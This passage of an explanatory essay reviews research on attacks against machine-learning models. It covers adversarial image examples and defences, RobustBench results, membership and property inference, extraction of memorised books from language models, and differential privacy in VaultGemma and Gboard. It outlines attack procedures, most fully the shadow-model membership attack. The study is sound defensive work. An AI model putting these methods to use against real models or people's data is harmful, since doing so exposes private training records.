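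In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, published a few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for recognising and rejecting adversarial examples. They defeated all ten, reducing each method's accuracy to chance, even when the attacker didn't know the detector's parameters. The most effective detector nearly doubled the size of the change an attacker needed.

A month later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) improved adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They treated it as a contest between an attacker, who picks the worst change δ within the limit, and a defender, who picks the parameters θ:

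minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)]

No one can solve the attacker's part exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with an iterative attack that starts at a random point within the limit and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. When they ran the attack from 100,000 starting points around the same image, it always ended at a similar loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with much higher loss.

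Their MNIST model still classified 89.3 per cent of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with changes of up to 0.3. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy there was 45.8 per cent with changes of up to 8 on a 255-point brightness scale. On unaltered photographs it was 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. They also found that one-step adversarial training at these larger limits gave no resistance to iterative attacks, because the networks had learned to handle only a narrow set of examples.

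The hope was partly fulfilled. By December 2017 there was a defence that substantially resisted a clearly stated class of attacks, but a photograph classifier using it was still wrong more than half the time under attack. Many other proposals failed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that later tests had found weaker than first reported.

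### Image defences in 2026

Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. According to a literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier tests had often overstated accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary models without such a defence. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

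| Images and limit per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2017 with the same limit on changes to the images, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked photographs. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so current methods may be able to do better than the leaderboard shows.

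Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Part of the gap in the table comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

A good score also applies only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* cites an evaluation of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Language models have similar problems. The same review cites a study that found systematic weaknesses in agents that process both text and images.

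### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which criticises much of this research. They looked for a real product or service that could be attacked only with changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past automatic copyright checks, but viewers will put up with a badly cropped picture. Spammers can design an image from scratch, and malware authors can rewrite their code as much as they like, provided it still works.

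A common example is a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car, which Papernot and colleagues had used to introduce their black-box attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also criticise how researchers measure changes, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under the usual norms.

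This is a strong objection to defences that give up several points of accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist changes few attackers would bother with. Tests that allow only small changes still have some use, because a model that fails against a tightly restricted attacker will also fail against one with more freedom, but passing such a test shows much less about a model's security.

The objection weakens the post less. Goodfellow's preferred definition of an adversarial example sets no limit on the size of the change. Papernot and Goodfellow's examples of black-box attacks are spam that evades a filter and web pages designed to rank highly, and attackers can make large changes to both. If real attackers have more freedom than the panda example suggests, models are easier to break than the post implies.

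### Can people be fooled too?

Papernot and Goodfellow write that machine learning "has not yet reached true human-level performance" because even a trivial adversary can make most algorithms fail. This assumes that people would cope better with the same kind of attack. Fourteen months later, both co-authored an experiment that tested this assumption, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018).

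Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so the researchers relied on transferability. They gave each of ten image classifiers an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then designed changes to fool all ten at once. They showed 38 volunteers each image for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes were noticeable, at 32 on the 255-point scale, which is eight times the ImageNet limit on RobustBench.

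The volunteers made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. To check whether the changes had merely made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same patterns upside down. The volunteers did better with the flipped patterns, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. In another test, the volunteers had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an altered airplane. They picked the attack's target label more often than they would have by chance.

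People with unlimited time generally still recognised the images correctly. The post's comparison therefore holds for people who have enough time to look, but those who get only a glimpse share some of the models' weaknesses. The comparison is uncertain even for people with enough time, because the attack on people was much weaker than a typical attack on a model. The researchers didn't have a volunteer's "parameters" or thousands of answers to train a substitute on. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with enough time may be more robust than models, or may be just as vulnerable to attacks that no one can yet design using artificial networks.

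## Recovering private data from a trained model

An attacker can also use a model to learn about the people whose data trained it, without changing the model's behaviour. Papernot and Goodfellow give the example of a phone keyboard that learns to complete words and phrases from what its users type. If one person types an unusual sequence, the keyboard should not suggest it on other people's phones unless enough other users have typed it too. A similar leak had already happened without an attacker. According to The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016), SwiftKey switched off its keyboard's cloud synchronisation that July after people saw strangers' email addresses and phone numbers among their suggestions. The fault was apparently in the synchronisation, not in how a model learned.

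Papernot and Goodfellow cite two attacks. In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. In the other, the attacker infers general facts about the data, such as what kinds of people it came from.

### Membership inference

The mere fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If researchers train a model on patients with a particular disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that the person has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov, 2016) describes an attack that requires only black-box access to the model.

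Training pushes a model to give a high probability to the correct label of each training example. If the model *overfits*, meaning that it learns quirks of those examples that don't hold more widely, it will be more confident and more accurate on them than on new ones. In one test, Google's machine learning service was used to train a model to sort customers into 100 types, using 10,000 records of which of 600 products each customer had bought. The model correctly classified about 99.9 per cent of its training records and about 66 per cent of new ones.

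To exploit this difference, an attacker has to know what the model's outputs look like for records it trained on, but has no confirmed examples. Shokri and colleagues create some by imitation:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the private ones and trains several *shadow models* on them, using the same online service if its algorithm is secret.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records that went into it and an equal number that did not, and labels each set of output probabilities "in" or "out".
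3. The attacker trains an attack classifier on these labelled cases, with a separate one for each class that the target model can output.
4. The attacker queries the target model with the record in question and runs the resulting probabilities through the attack classifier.

The table gives results for models that Google's service trained. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members. Half of the tested records were members, so random guessing would give a precision of about 50 per cent.

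| Task | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Shopping records | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Places visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Income from census data | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack failed on the census model, which hardly overfitted. But overfitting doesn't fully explain how well the attack works. It did much worse on the model trained on places visited than on the model that sorted shoppers into 100 types, although the gap between training and test accuracy was about as large for both. Shokri and colleagues found that models with more classes leak more, since their outputs carry more information, and that the type of model also affects how much leaks.

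The best result looks more threatening than it is because the test used equal numbers of members and non-members. On the 100-class shopping task, the attack flagged 99.4 per cent of members with a precision of 93.5 per cent, which means it also flagged about 7 per cent of non-members. If only one in a hundred tested records had been a member, the same error rates would have meant that only about 13 per cent of flagged records were members.

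Attackers may not need the shadow models. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a method that counts a record as part of the training data if the model's confidence on it is above a set level. This method was almost as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow models' outputs.

### What the post gets wrong about the attack

Papernot and Goodfellow write that the attacker uses gradients to look for points about which the model is highly confident. But in the October 2016 version of the paper they cite, Shokri and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and never computes a gradient.

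In the paper, searching for high-confidence points is only one of three ways to get training data for the shadow models. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its entries at random, and keeps the change if the target model's confidence in a chosen class does not fall. Each finished record took 156 queries on average. With shadow models trained on these records, the attack had a precision of 89.6 per cent on the shopping task but found only 53 per cent of members. An attacker who has similar real data can skip the search and query the target model once for each record in question.

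The post also places the paper "in the context of deep neural networks". Shokri and colleagues attacked small neural networks, but their main targets were Google and Amazon models whose type they did not know.

### General facts about the training data

For the other attack, the post cites the 2015 journal version of *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, which Ateniese, Felici and colleagues first released in 2013. The attacker picks a property that the target's training data may have and trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains another classifier to predict from a model's parameters which group the model belongs to, and applies this classifier to the target.

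Ateniese and colleagues used this to find out whether a speech recogniser had learned from speakers with an Indian accent, although it was trained without accent labels. Their classifier judged one speech sound at a time and was right about 97 per cent of the time on the five most revealing sounds. In a second experiment, they inferred with about 96 per cent accuracy whether the training data of a network-traffic classifier included visits to Google's search engine.

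These were easy cases because Ateniese and colleagues deliberately trained their models on heavily biased data, and they acknowledge that nobody would be likely to sell such models. They also had full access to the parameters, whereas the post describes its privacy attacks as working "by observing the model's prediction". They wanted to know whether a company could discover what made a competitor's product better. They were not studying privacy, and they state that they do not care about protecting individual records. The post's privacy heading fits this work only when the inferred fact is sensitive for the people in the data.

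### Differential privacy

Papernot and Goodfellow write that preventing privacy attacks usually requires some randomness in the learning algorithm, and they cite *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009). Ordinary training of a simple classifier is deterministic, so replacing one record near the boundary between classes produces a visibly different model. If training is random, the same model could have come from either dataset.

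*Differential privacy* makes this precise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of models that the training algorithm A might output. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every such choice,

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

With a smaller ε, one record can change the outcome less. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and Chaudhuri and colleagues set it to zero in their version.

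The definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines the trained model and decides whether Alice's record was in the data. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "in". If D contains Alice's record, the probability on the left is the attacker's true positive rate, the chance of correctly answering "in". If D′ has someone else's record in its place, the probability on the right is the false positive rate, the chance of wrongly answering "in". Therefore

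true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent and δ is negligible. With ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members, however much computing power they have and even if they know every other record. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100 per cent, which is no use. But if the attacker accepts a false positive rate of only 0.01 per cent, ε = 8 still limits them to identifying about 30 per cent of members.

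Chaudhuri and colleagues offer two ways to achieve this. The first is to train a classifier as usual and then add random noise to its parameters. They prove that replacing one of n records can move the parameters by at most 2/(nΛ), where Λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and the noise has to be just large enough to hide a shift of that size. More data therefore requires less noise. The second is to add a random term to the loss before training minimises it, which usually reduces accuracy less.

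Adding noise can still make a model much less accurate. Chaudhuri and colleagues predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Ordinary logistic regression had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. At the very strict setting of ε = 0.1, the error rate was 21.6 per cent with noise in the loss and 24 per cent with noise in the parameters. Always guessing "no" would give about 25 per cent. On the easier task of detecting attacks in network traffic, noise in the loss raised the error rate from 0.16 to 1.13 per cent.

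Differential privacy does not stop the attack by Ateniese and colleagues. They trained a differentially private model to group network traffic and could still easily tell whether the training data included visits to Google. One person's record has little effect on a differentially private model, but a pattern shared by thousands of records must affect it for the model to learn anything.

### Membership and memorisation in language models

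Membership inference is harder against large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data and make fewer passes over it, so they overfit less to any single example.

Researchers have disagreed about how much harder it is. Several papers reported attacks with an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problem with these results. The tests used text from before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer writing. In properly controlled tests, such attacks often barely beat guessing.

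Hayes and colleagues then tried a much stronger attack, which compares the target with 128 reference models trained on different samples of the data. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When the models made one pass through a suitable amount of text, as is common in practice, the attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. The attack did much better when training repeated the text. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

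These results suggest that the early scores were too high, but that the risk is real. Few attackers could afford 128 copies of a commercial language model, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what real attacks would achieve. But the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that attacks work much better on fine-tuned models, and that combining weak signals from many sentences can reliably reveal whether a document was in the training data. The results for pretraining are therefore little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes a model on a small set of customer records.

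A model can also have a low membership score and still have memorised training data. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long, nearly verbatim passages of books from four deployed models, although most attempts yielded 10 per cent of a book or less (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). An earlier study of models that anyone can download, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), found that Llama 3 and later versions had memorised some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Famous books probably appear in the training data many times, so these findings are weak evidence about a private record that appears once. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and how easily the attacker could detect that it was in the training data,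 so a developer has to test for both.

### Language models with a privacy guarantee

Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs require a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. In 2016, Goodfellow and six co-authors published DP-SGD, a method that works for deep networks, although the post doesn't cite it. At each training step, DP-SGD caps the size of each example's gradient to limit its influence, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

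Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, an openly available language model with 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with a negligible δ, which means an attacker with a 1 per cent false positive rate can identify at most 7.4 per cent of members of the training set. They checked about a million samples of the training text and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

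The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count separately, and that their sampling could include a document up to seven times. If a passage appears in seven sequences, the inequality applies seven times, so e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which offers practically no protection.

VaultGemma is also much less capable than a comparable model without the guarantee. It scored 11.2 per cent on a trivia test, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, and Sinha and colleagues judged it roughly as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

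Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models also state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when its original training data was collected, and had it write articles on those products. An automated checker marked 37.7 per cent of the claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. Only the ε = 8 score differed significantly from the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning the figure was 32.9 per cent, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing reliable about the new products. Accuracy fell even though both privacy settings are loose and give little formal protection at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

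Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to appear several times in the data before a privately trained model learned it. This is a serious drawback for a medical model that needs to know about rare conditions, but for a keyboard it is close to what Papernot and Goodfellow asked for.

### Phone keyboards today

Google's keyboard, Gboard, now works roughly as the post recommends. *Federated learning* describes how phones train a shared model while each user's text stays on the phone. Google first tried this in 2017 and added formal differential privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Xu in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word had such guarantees, and that Google would require them for future launches.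 Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* later reported such guarantees for every Gboard language model in use that had trained on users' data.

Google applies the guarantee to each user, which suits a keyboard better than VaultGemma's guarantee for each sequence. Someone may type their own address hundreds of times, but every repetition counts as part of one person's data. The model can still learn a new slang word that thousands of people type. Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, describe how Google finds such words on users' phones, also with differential privacy.

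The level of protection this gives a user depends on ε. Xu calls ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one, but at ε = 10 the formula gives no useful limit on an attacker with a 1 per cent false positive rate. The guarantee also covers only what people type. Google first trains these models on text from the web, which it treats as public, so the guarantee doesn't cover an address that someone posted online.
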